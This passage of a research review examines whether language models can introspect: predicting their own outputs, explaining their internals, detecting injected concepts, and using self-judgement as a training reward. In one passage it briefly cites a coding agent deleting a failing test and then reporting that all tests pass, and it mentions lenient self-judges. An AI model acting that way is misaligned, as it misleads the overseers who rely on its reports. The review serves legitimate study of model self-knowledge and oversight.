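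If they are right, the private information is in the weights, so a fresh copy of the model would do equally well. An outsider who can query the model doesn't need the prediction either, because asking it the original question takes about as much compute as asking it to predict its response, and gives the actual response. Self-prediction of this kind therefore doesn't meet the strict definition of introspection, even though another model trained on thousands of examples can't match it.

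Singh and colleagues accept that self-simulation uses privileged access, but point out that it doesn't require the model to represent its own states. The model computes a word and then finds that word's second letter, as it could with a word someone else supplied.

The skill was also narrow. Training improved one closely related task in a set of tests of what models know about themselves and their circumstances, but it did not consistently improve the others, and it did not clearly help models coordinate with copies of themselves.

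### Self-prediction without special training

Naphade and colleagues looked for the same advantage in models that had not been trained in self-prediction. Their benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. In one, a model forecasts its own ethical choices. In another, it predicts a particular word of its answer, such as the third. In the third task, it reads a response and works out which of several similar prompts produced it. In the fourth, a model writes ten clues to a secret word and a fresh copy of the model tries to guess it. Models scored between 91% and 99% on this last task, which left little room for any benefit from reading their own clues.

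The comparison between models doesn't match them by ability, but differences in ability probably didn't produce the advantage. If every model predicts every other, a strong model raises both its own score and the average against which the others are measured, so the two effects largely cancel when researchers average over all the models. This holds if the comparison group contains all the other models. The main text describes the group that way, but the caption of the results chart refers to the best-scoring other models.

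A more serious problem is that the other models may have known too little about the model they were meant to predict. The prompts printed for the benchmark all ask a model about its own output, such as the word "you will output". If the other models received these prompts, they were predicting their own behaviour while the researchers scored them on another model's. The paper also doesn't describe giving them examples of the target model's behaviour, whereas the outside models in Binder and colleagues' study had many. Naphade and colleagues also chose tasks on which models respond differently. A model that followed its own tendencies would then match its own behaviour better than other models would, so the result is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

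They propose that ordinary training produces self-prediction as a by-product. To test this, they trained Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to use randomly assigned words as the first or second word of its answers. After this training, the model was better at naming the assigned word when asked what its first word would be, although it had never trained on such questions. But the researchers allowed it to reply only with one of the 50 assigned words. A learned association between each question and its assigned word might be enough to pass this test.

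Naphade and colleagues also tested whether the wider spread of attention during ethical forecasts affects the outcome. They copied the forecast's attention pattern in one late layer of Qwen3-32B into the immediate answer, which reproduced 23.9% of the change in the model's leaning between the two options. The pattern therefore affects the outcome, but most of the change must come from elsewhere.

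### Explaining what happens inside

A model can predict a response without knowing how the network produces it. Li, Guo and colleagues trained models to answer questions about a target model's internal computation, taking the correct answers from experiments on the target. In one task, the trained model received a direction in the target's hidden states and had to describe the text that activates it. If "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" activate the direction, a good description is "city names".

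The table gives results for explaining Llama-3.1-8B. The middle column gives scores out of 100 for descriptions of individual features, judged against reference descriptions. The last column shows how well descriptions of complete hidden states, which the explainers had not trained on, predicted where those states were active (a correlation multiplied by 100).

| Explainer | Features | Complete states |
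|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (the target) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, untrained translation | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained translation | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The target model explained its own computation far better than Qwen explained it, but the target's close relatives did about as well as the target on individual features. Llama-3-8B, an earlier version with the same architecture, also matched the target on complete states. On the same text, Llama-3-8B's hidden states are about 97% similar to the target's, while Qwen's have almost no similarity to them.

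The 70-billion-parameter model has longer vectors, so it needed an extra component to translate the target's states into its own format. It did much better when Li, Guo and colleagues first trained this component to match the two models' states. The benefit therefore comes from having hidden states in a similar format, which a model's relatives also have. Singh and colleagues call this an architectural consequence, since another model has to learn a translation that the target doesn't need.

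The format still greatly reduces the training needed. With 0.8% of the training features, Llama reached 71% of its eventual score on feature descriptions, while Qwen reached 35% of its eventual score, which was lower than Llama's. Developers who need descriptions of a model's internals may have good reason to train that model, or a closely related one, to produce them.

Li, Guo and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of changing a model's hidden states. They ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", replaced some of its hidden states with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the next word changed and what it became. After training, Qwen3-8B was exactly right about its own results 64.0% of the time, and Llama-3.1-8B was exactly right about Qwen's 54.1% of the time. On Llama's results, Llama scored 48.6% and Qwen 41.7%. On average, the models scored 8.4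 percentage points higher on their own results than the other model did.

Most of the advantage did not come from reading the inserted state. When Li, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen to explain itself without showing it that state, it still scored 59.9%, higher than Llama scored with the state. The correct reply includes the word the target would output, and Qwen may be able to get this word by working out how it would complete the sentence. If so, much of the apparent self-explanation is self-prediction.

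### Descriptions that need only the text

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested related methods, in which one language model, the verbaliser, describes another's hidden states in words. Researchers had evaluated these methods by asking for facts. For example, they would give the verbaliser the hidden states from a text that mentions the United States and ask for the country's currency.

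The verbaliser didn't need the hidden states to answer. Across six kinds of fact, a trained verbaliser built from Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time, and so was the ordinary Llama model given only the text. For Ministral 8B, the verbaliser scored 61% and the model given only the text scored 68%. Each verbaliser started from the same model as its target, so any private information should have been easy to use.

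Even a verbaliser that depends on the hidden states may use them only to recover the text. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues trained another model to reconstruct the text from the states, then had an ordinary model answer from the reconstruction. The ordinary model did about as well as the trained verbaliser on most of the six kinds of fact. They also built a test in which the verbaliser's knowledge differed from the target's, and the descriptions often reflected the verbaliser's.

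These results don't refute Li, Guo and colleagues, whose questions about tampering can't be answered from the original text alone. But they show why the score without the inserted state matters, since an explainer can be accurate about a model's internals while getting most of its information elsewhere.

### Reporting preferences learned in training

A model that makes a choice for a reason might be able to state the reason. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini reasons that nobody could guess. They invented 100 shoppers, each with a different kind of purchase, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Five attributes described every option, and for each shopper a random number between −100 and 100 set the weight of each attribute. If $\omega_i$ is the weight of attribute $i$ and $o_i$ is an option's value on it, the shopper picks the option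 with the larger

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i o_i.$$

The models trained on 50 choices by each shopper and never saw the weights. Their later choices followed the intended weights closely, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, Plunkett and colleagues asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights behind the models' choices. The original models, which had not trained on the choices, gave reports nearly unrelated to those weights (0.10 and −0.01), so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result.

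Training on correct reports for half of the shoppers raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. According to Singh and colleagues, the training also raised the correlation for preferences that the models already had, from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

The original models are weak outsiders because they had no evidence about the shoppers. A fairer outsider would be a different model trained on the same choices and asked to state the weights behind them. Simple statistics on a model's choices can also recover the weights, which is how Plunkett and colleagues measured them. Because the choices belonged to named characters, the models may have learned facts about characters such as Macbeth that they could recall without observing how they decide. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected. The improvement on existing preferences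 is harder to explain as recall of facts about the shoppers.

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the experiment on open models to see what changes when reports become accurate. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by Qwen3-32B's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended ones, but its reports correlated at only about 0.25 with its choices. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model had received no training in reporting. Smaller Qwen models learned to choose about as well, but their reports never became accurate under the same training.

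Where a model stores its learned preferences seems to affect how accurately it reports them. When Atkinson and colleagues removed the effects of training layer by layer, they found the preferences five or six layers earlier in the model that reported them accurately. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of the 40 layers in a 14-billion-parameter model, which forced it to store the preferences early. Its reports were markedly more accurate than when they trained all the layers. A preference stored late in the network can still influence a choice between two options, but it may arrive too late for the layers that turn it into a statement.

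They also looked for a sign of accurate reporting that doesn't require checking the reports. For 32 pairs of models, they measured how much each part of the newly trained weights contributed to choosing and to reporting. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in accurate reporters and 0.08 in inaccurate ones. In the accurate reporters, both tasks relied most on layer 38. In the inaccurate ones, reporting also relied most on layer 38, but choosing relied most on layer 49.

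This is promising evidence that an accurate report can come from the same internal source as the choice. But Atkinson and colleagues built every accurate reporter on the 3,000-step model and every inaccurate one on the 1,000-step model, so the measure may detect some other effect of longer training. To rule that out, it would need to work on accurate and inaccurate reporters built on the same model.

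### Admitting what influenced an answer

Users would most like a model to report things it has reason to hide, such as a broken rule or an answer copied from a hint. Much rule-breaking leaves a record. For example, if a coding agent deletes a failing test and then reports that all tests pass, anyone can find the deletion in the log. A self-judge has no obvious advantage in such cases, and Khullar and colleagues' tests suggest that it may be more lenient than a judge in a new conversation.

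The log doesn't show whether a hint changed an answer. Li, Guo and colleagues added hints such as "The answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and asked how the target model's answer would change without them. The hint had changed Qwen3-8B's answer on about two-thirds of the test questions, but before training, Qwen predicted a change only 8.6% of the time. After training, it was exactly right about its own answers 83.4% of the time, while Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the same record, was exactly right about Qwen's answers 58.1% of the time.

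Part of that gap reflects ability, since Llama was the weaker explainer overall. In predicting just whether the answer would change, scored with both outcomes weighted equally, Qwen led Llama by 16.5 points when Qwen was the target. Llama led Qwen by only 2.9 points when Llama was the target. Binder and colleagues found no self-advantage in a similar test of whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway a model. Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own reactions with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%. Models may give way to users in patterns that a capable outsider can learn from examples.

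Someone who can query the model can test the hint's influence more directly by removing the hint and asking again. A trained self-report is most useful when that isn't possible, for example when the influence is spread through a long document and the user doesn't know what to remove.

### From predicting an answer to judging it

A model that can predict its own answer doesn't necessarily know whether the answer is right, as Binder and colleagues note. If it simulates answering "Sydney", it can identify the answer's second character, but the simulation gives it no new information about Australia.

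Simulation could help indirectly by showing how strongly the model favours an answer. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might compute the probabilities of its possible answers and turn them into a statement such as "I'm 80% confident". At best, this would measure how consistent the model's answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. This may be why self-advantages are large when models predict their own words and close to zero when they predict whether their answers are correct.

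Once a model has written its answer, it no longer needs to predict it. A self-judge could simulate a new answer and compare it with the old one, but it may make the same mistake twice, as models usually did in Jin and colleagues' medical image tests. A judge that relied on this comparison would approve most of the errors in those tests.

Accurate explanations have a similar limit, because a model can report exactly how it weighed price against natural light and still recommend a bad flat. An explanation becomes useful when the user knows something about the cause it identifies. If a model reports that it answered B because of a hint, and the user knows the hint was chosen at random, the user has good reason to discount the answer.

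## Detecting changes to its own internal states

Researchers can rarely check a model's description of its own state, because they don't know the right description. In concept injection, they avoid this problem by adding a known concept to the model's hidden states and asking whether it notices anything. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, used this method to test Anthropic's Claude models, and other researchers have since tried it on open models.

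### How concept injection works

To build a vector for bread, Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its hidden state at one layer, just before it began to reply. He did the same for 100 other words, took the average, and subtracted it:

$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - a_{\text{baseline}}.$$

The result represents what is distinctive about the model's state when it is about to discuss bread. In a new conversation, he added this vector to the hidden states $h_\ell$ at the same layer:

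$$h'_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}},$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the injection. If $\alpha$ is too small, the model usually reports nothing. If it is too large, the model talks about nothing but the concept or produces garbled text.

The user tells the model that they can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials. They then ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues throughout the reply.

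Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, and named the right concept. The claim also could not come after the first mention of the concept, because an injected vector tends to make a model mention the concept whether or not it detects anything. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as "my typical amphitheaters", and only then remarked that this was odd, which a reader of the reply could also have noticed.

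The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so a person or a fresh copy of the model that sees only the prompt can do no better than guess whether there was one. Singh and colleagues criticize Lindsey's conclusions but accept that his design requires privileged access.

### What the Claude models reported

Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials when the injection was about two-thirds of the way through the network and at the best strength. It never claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection. If half of all trials contained an injection, Opus 4.1 would be right 60% of the time at these rates, compared with 50% for guessing.

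Lindsey ran 50 trials at each setting, so a measured rate of 20% is compatible with a true rate from about 11% to 33%. Choosing the best layer and strength after the trials also inflates the measured rate slightly.

Lindsey tested whether injections make a model more likely to answer "yes" in general by injecting the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions whose answer is no, such as whether most spiders have six legs. Opus 4.1 didn't say "yes" more often. Lindsey also tested whether the model might claim a detection because doing so let it talk about the injected concept, such as bread. When the prompt invited Opus 4.1 to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing, the model still succeeded at the detection task on 18% of trials.

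The ability depended heavily on the prompt. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the injection. The ability also depended on training. Base models often falsely claimed to detect injected thoughts, and none detected real injections at a rate higher than its false alarm rate. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found that detection was strongest when a model was in its trained assistant role, with no false positives across a variety of prompts. They conclude that the training that turns a base model into an assistant largely brings out the ability.

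### Words that the model did not choose

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to self-judgment, because the model has to assess something in its own reply. The user shows the model a sentence, such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall", and asks what word it brings to mind. The researcher writes the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". The user then asks, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

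Models typically answered that the inserted word was an accident. Lindsey then repeated the conversation but injected the vector for "bread" into the hidden states for the sentence, at positions before the inserted word. Opus 4.1 often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for having thought of it. In one case the reason was so strained that the model withdrew it a moment later.

Lindsey tried this with 50 pairs of sentences and words. Injecting a concept that matched the inserted word made the model disown it significantly less often than injecting an unrelated concept did. Injecting the matching concept later, while the user was asking about the word, had no similar effect. The model's answer therefore depended partly on its hidden states from before the word appeared. Injection worked best slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that had worked best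 for detecting injected thoughts had no effect here, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the word against a stored record of what it had intended to say. He suggests that certain attention heads, the units within a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens, could make the comparison. Alternatively, the model may reread the sentence and work out afresh what it would have said. The experiment doesn't fully separate these explanations, because rereading the sentence would also rely on the hidden states that Lindsey altered. He confirmed that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but it might do that and still treat the sentence as related to bread, which would make "bread" look like a reasonable answer.

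Under either explanation, the model uses more than the visible words. This doesn't yet give it an advantage over an outside judge, because any reader would suspect that "bread" was a mistake in response to a sentence about a painting. On the trials with a matching injection, the stored states made the verdict less accurate, since the model identified as its own a word it hadn't chosen. A harder test would insert words the model could plausibly have said and compare its verdicts with those of another model that read the same conversation.

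Comparing an answer with the model's earlier hidden states could catch some errors. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and "Sydney" 0.05, but the sampling step draws "Sydney". The earlier states favour Canberra, so the model could detect the mismatch and reject its answer. The check would miss the error if the model had favoured Sydney all along, because the earlier states would match the answer.

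### Detecting a change without identifying it

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the detection experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. It scored detecting an injection separately from naming the concept. Depending on the layer, Qwen claimed to detect an injection on 3.6% to 53.9% of coherent trials but named the right concept on only 1.3% to 13.9%. Llama's highest rates were 31.7% for detection and 12.9% for naming. Neither model claimed a detection in the trials without an injection, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

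When the models guessed wrong, they tended to name common, concrete and pleasant things whatever the concept was. Nearly three-quarters of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. If the models had partial information about the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

In other experiments, Lederman and Mahowald changed how often the models named the concept while barely changing how often they detected the injection. When the injection stopped at the end of the user's question, Qwen claimed to detect something about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less. Qwen's wrong guesses also came earlier, about 12 words into its reply, while correct ones came about 15 to 43 words in, depending on the layer. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual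 but not what it is, and that a continuing injection later pushes them towards the right word. They compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, who may notice a change in their own thinking and then invent an explanation for it.

Lindsey's own account is similar. He considers it unsurprising that a model names the injected concept once it has noticed the injection, since injecting a concept tends to make models talk about it. He thinks the noticing needs more explanation, and suggests a mechanism that detects when hidden states don't fit their context.

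*Latent Introspection* offers some evidence that models also retain information about an injected concept. The researchers stopped the injection before asking the model about it. With a more informative prompt, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model detected the injection 39.9% of the time, up from 0.3%, and the researchers could partly recover which concept they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can have a lasting effect that makes the right word more probable without the model recognising anything.

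Training can improve both detection and identification. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa trained models to detect injections with up to 95.5% accuracy and to identify up to 71.2% of concepts absent from the training examples, with no false positives. These results show what models can learn, but the training may have given them a new mechanism for the task.

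A model judging its own answer could benefit from detecting that something is wrong, even if it can't identify what. A warning about "Sydney" would give it a reason to look up the capital. But the warning would have to occur when the answer is wrong, and most of the dispute about injection is about what triggers such warnings.

### What else sets off the alarm

Lederman and Mahowald also asked the injected models questions to which the answer was obviously no. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two well, it answered yes on 29% of coherent trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and on 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At such layers, the models always answered yes more often when asked about injected thoughts of their own, so Lederman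 and Mahowald still think the models introspect. But a good part of the raw detection rate evidently comes from a tendency to answer yes to strange questions.

*Introspection or entropy?* argues that the problem is more general. In the open models its author tested, an injection raised the score for "yes" even on questions such as "Is the Earth flat?" Lederman and Mahowald found little sign of this with simple factual questions, where injection lowered the probability of "yes" relative to "no". Lindsey found no bias toward "yes" in Opus 4.1's replies, so the bias seems to vary between models. Researchers need to measure it in each model before they interpret that model's detection rate.

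Singh and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish a disturbance of their hidden states from a strange prompt. In their "gaslight" condition, they left the hidden states alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections. But when the models had to choose between an injected thought and no injection, they often classified gaslight trials as injections.

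That result alone is not very damaging, because neither option described what had happened. So Singh and colleagues added a third option for manipulation through the prompt. Llama did little better than chance and tended to choose "injection", while Qwen tended to answer that nothing had happened. Gemma-3-27B, which largely reproduced Lindsey's result with two options, also failed with three. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be responding to anything irregular, whether it comes from the prompt or a change to their hidden states.

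Their experiment undermines the claim that these models know that someone has altered their hidden states, but it doesn't show that the models lack private information. An ordinary injection trial uses the same prompt as a control trial, so any apparent irregularity must be inside the network. A model with only a general sensitivity to irregularity couldn't reliably identify the source of a disturbance, but it might not need to do so to judge its own output. It would need that sensitivity to distinguish wrong answers from right ones, and a strange but harmless prompt could trigger it even when the answer is right.

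Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, because outsiders can't alter those models' hidden states. Claude may behave differently from the models they did test. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no success on that model under Lindsey's strict scoring, and its author suspects the difference comes from how Anthropic trains the assistant's character. Lederman and Mahowald got correct answers from the same Llama model, but they excluded incoherent replies when calculating their rates and used a lenient grader, which could explain much of the disagreement.

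Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, reviewed a year of this research and repeated the main experiments on a wide range of models. He calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that explanations that don't involve introspection can account for much of the apparent ability in open models. He also examined how much models' denials of having mental states affect their answers. He thinks researchers with access to the strongest candidates for introspection now have to show that those models really are different. That seems right, and the gaslight test with three options would be a good place for Anthropic to start.

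### Reports that follow the text

A model can report an internal state accurately without consulting it. In an experiment that Singh and colleagues re-examined, Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) gave a model sentences describing actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. They labelled each sentence according to the model's hidden states and showed the model some labelled examples. The model could then predict the labels of new sentences, which Ji-An and colleagues took as evidence that it could monitor its states.

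Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the vectors for the input words, before any layer had processed them. These classifiers matched or beat the model at predicting labels that came from the main directions in which the hidden states varied. Other labels came from a probe that detected ethical violations. When the researchers retrained this probe on shuffled labels, so that its output no longer followed the meaning of the sentence, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always choosing the more common label.

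They found much the same in an experiment by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026) on conflicting beliefs. In one example, a model that could name Paris as the capital of France was given evidence for Rome. The experiment sorted the model's hidden states into three groups by how strongly they favoured Paris, and the model had to predict which group its own fell into. Llama 3 70B was right 46% of the time. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome", or their equivalents in other examples, was right 50% of the time.

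These results show that the models didn't need private information to succeed, but they may still have used some. The shuffled labels are also a hard test, because they define an arbitrary direction that the model may not use. A model that fails to report such a direction might still be able to report a state it does use, such as uncertainty about a fact.

*Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) shows that training doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Tang and colleagues trained small models to report internal quantities such as the activation of a single neuron, which is one of the numbers an MLP computes. If a neuron is active on the names of cities, a model could learn to report a high value at "Paris" because Paris is a city, without reading the neuron. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass. They tested for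 it by changing the neuron's value while the model was running and checking whether the report changed to match.

After ordinary training, the models' reports closely followed the natural values but often did not reflect the replacements. For signals in late layers, away from the end of the text, the reports were no better than chance. Tang and colleagues then included replaced values in the training, so that the models could do well only by reporting the value actually present. This corrected most of the failure to reflect replacements and also made reports of natural values more accurate, particularly for unfamiliar kinds of text such as Bengali.

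The skill didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of training. Tang and colleagues also didn't train a different model to predict the same values, so they leave open whether the reports show privileged access. But their test shows why injection matters, because changing a state can establish that a model's report comes from that state, which high accuracy on ordinary text can't do.

### Trying to change a hidden state

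Neurofeedback studies test whether a model can control its internal states. In human neurofeedback, people watch a display of their brain activity, such as a circle that grows and shrinks, and learn to influence it without knowing what it measures. *In-Context Neurofeedback* gave four models a score and had them try to raise it while repeating a fixed sentence. The score came from a probe for sentiment, moral acceptability or truth. Some sessions rewarded one end of the probe's scale, such as positive sentiment, and others the opposite end.

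A model that controlled its states should have moved them in opposite directions in the two cases. In the sentiment test, the probe's output mostly drifted upwards in both cases, and also when the scores were random. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the right direction, either in the probe's output or in the model's description of the sentence, but all the effects were small.

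In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) had a model write sentences to raise or lower a score based on either its own hidden states or another model's. Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points on a 100-point scale, and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts, so they were probably learning from the feedback which sentences worked.

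Baldelli and colleagues ruled out that strategy by fixing the sentence, and seven of ten models then showed no control. The other three, including Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, separated their high and low scores by at most about 2 points. These small effects are evidence that a model can respond to feedback by processing the same sentence differently. They have little direct bearing on self-judgment, since a model might detect a state it can't control.

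### From an injected concept to an ordinary mistake

An injected vector is anomalous because the model's weights and the text would never have produced it. A firmly learned falsehood creates no such mismatch, so a mechanism that detects anomalies would miss it.

Other mistakes might leave a signal that the model could detect. "Sydney" and "Canberra" might both be active in the network as competing answers, or the question might concern a place that the model barely knows. Lindsey cites earlier research that found a mechanism in a language model for recognising whether it knows about a person or thing. This mechanism seemed to work separately from those that retrieve the facts. But nobody has shown that such natural signals are strong enough for the detection mechanism to pick up. Opus 4.1 missed most injections even at the best strength, and it usually didn't report weaker ones.

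The mechanisms for reporting natural and replaced values may overlap. In the trained models, Tang and colleagues compared the attention heads that carried natural values to the report with those that carried replaced values, and many heads carried both. Disabling the most important heads for natural values considerably impaired reports of replaced values, but disabling the most important heads for replaced values had a smaller effect on reports of natural ones. Reading a natural signal therefore seems to take more than detecting a disturbance, at least in these small models and for single neurons.

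An experiment on ordinary mistakes would need both an intervention on the model's internal states and an outside judge. Researchers could choose factual questions that a model gets right about half the time, and use a probe to find an internal signal of weak retrieval. The model would answer each question and then judge its answer. On some trials, the researchers would change the signal in the stored states between these two steps, leaving the text as it was. They would keep the new value within the signal's natural range on other questions, because the model might detect a larger change merely as an irregular state. Control trials would use equally large changes in unrelated directions. An outside model of similar ability, trained on the same marked answers, would judge the same text.

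| Does the verdict follow the altered signal? | Does the self-judge beat the outside judge when nothing is altered? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model uses private information to find its mistakes |
| Yes | No | The signal affects the verdict but adds nothing useful to the text |
| No | Yes | The advantage comes from some other source |
| No | No | The model has no useful access to this signal |

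The experiment looks feasible, because researchers working with the delegate game have already changed models' stated confidence by altering particular directions in their hidden states. If the result matched the first row, the experimenters could confirm it by fixing the signal at its average value on every question, which should remove the self-judge's lead over the outside judge.

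## Using self-judgement as a training reward

A developer who trusts a model's judgement of its own answers can use that judgement to train the model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. The scores usually come from people, an answer key or tests that run the model's code. An intrinsic reward comes from the model itself, with no outside check. It costs little and could in principle work on problems that nobody knows how to mark. The risk is that when the model approves a wrong answer, training makes it more likely to repeat the mistake.

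Many recent experiments use a method called GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. At each step, the model writes several answers to each question, often eight. If answer $i$ has reward $r_i$, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{sd}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover only the answers to that question. The software makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable, and the updated model then writes the next batch. The reward therefore only has to rank answers to the same question correctly. If all eight answers get the same score, the model learns nothing from the question.

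Models are known to overrate their own answers, but subtracting the mean score removes this bias when it inflates every answer by the same amount. The bias still harms training when it raises the scores of some wrong answers more than those of the right ones.

### Verdicts, agreement and certainty

The most direct intrinsic reward is the model's own verdict. The model reads question $x$ and its answer $y$, and the reward is

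$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model judges } y \text{ correct,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

or a mark on some scale. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Weizhe Yuan and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, place it among methods for general tasks, where answers often can't be compared with a key.

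A second kind of reward uses agreement. In TTRL, or test-time reinforcement learning, which Yuxin Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, the model answers each question several times and the most common final answer serves as the key:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ gives the most common answer,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If five of eight answers name Sydney as Australia's capital and three name Canberra, training makes "Sydney" more probable.

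The third kind rewards certainty. Intuitor, which Xuandong Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores an answer of $n$ tokens by its average self-certainty,

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, p_t\big), \qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(U\,\|\,p_t) = -\frac{1}{V}\sum_{v=1}^{V}\log\big(V\,p_t(v)\big),$$

where $p_t$ is the model's probability distribution for token $t$, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $U$ gives every token the same probability. The score is zero when the model has no preference among tokens, and it grows as the model concentrates its probability on a few. With a vocabulary of three tokens, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 score 0.07, while 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 score 1.98. The formula for each position doesn't mention which token the model chose, let alone whether it was right.

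These rewards differ in who could supply them. An outside judge could give the verdicts instead of the model, and anyone who can query the model can count how often it gives each answer. Computing self-certainty requires the model's full output probabilities, which someone who sees only its text doesn't have. Self-certainty is therefore the clearest case of training on private information, and its results show how much such information can improve a model.

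### What a certainty reward can do

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, to keep training from wrecking what the model already does well. Suppose that the starting model gives answer $y$ the probability $\pi_0(y)$, and that training looks for new probabilities $\pi$ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution is

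$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},$$

with $Z$ chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, take the logarithm of $\pi^*$ and substitute it into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z - \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so that is where the objective is largest.

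Now let the reward be the starting model's own log-probability, $r(y) = \log \pi_0(y)$, which is a simple measure of certainty. Then

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\cdot\pi_0(y)^{1/\beta} = \pi_0(y)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, training squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Answers that started at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 move to about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. With a weaker penalty of $\beta = 0.1$, training raises each probability to the 11th power instead, and the first answer ends up above 0.99. The ranking of the answers stays the same. Researchers call this sharpening, as in the title of a 2024 paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues on how language models improve themselves.

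Training doesn't change the model's favourite answer, so a model that always gives its favourite gains nothing. A model that samples its answers gains when the favourite is right. Suppose the favourite is right on 60 of 100 such questions and the second answer is right on the other 40. Average accuracy starts at 42%, rises to 49% with $\beta = 1$ and approaches 60% as the penalty weakens. Taking the most common of many samples would have given 60% without any training. A right answer that is a close second can also gain at first, but it loses probability as the exponent grows. If the favourite has probability 0.4, the right answer 0.35 and five others 0.05 each, squaring raises the right answer to 0.42, but an exponent of 11 cuts it to 0.19.

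Two features of real training complicate this picture. Intrinsic rewards normally come from the current model, not the starting one, so each update raises the rewards for whatever the last update favoured. If the reward is the current log-probability, the objective becomes

$$(1-\beta)\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi(y) + \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\pi_0(y).$$

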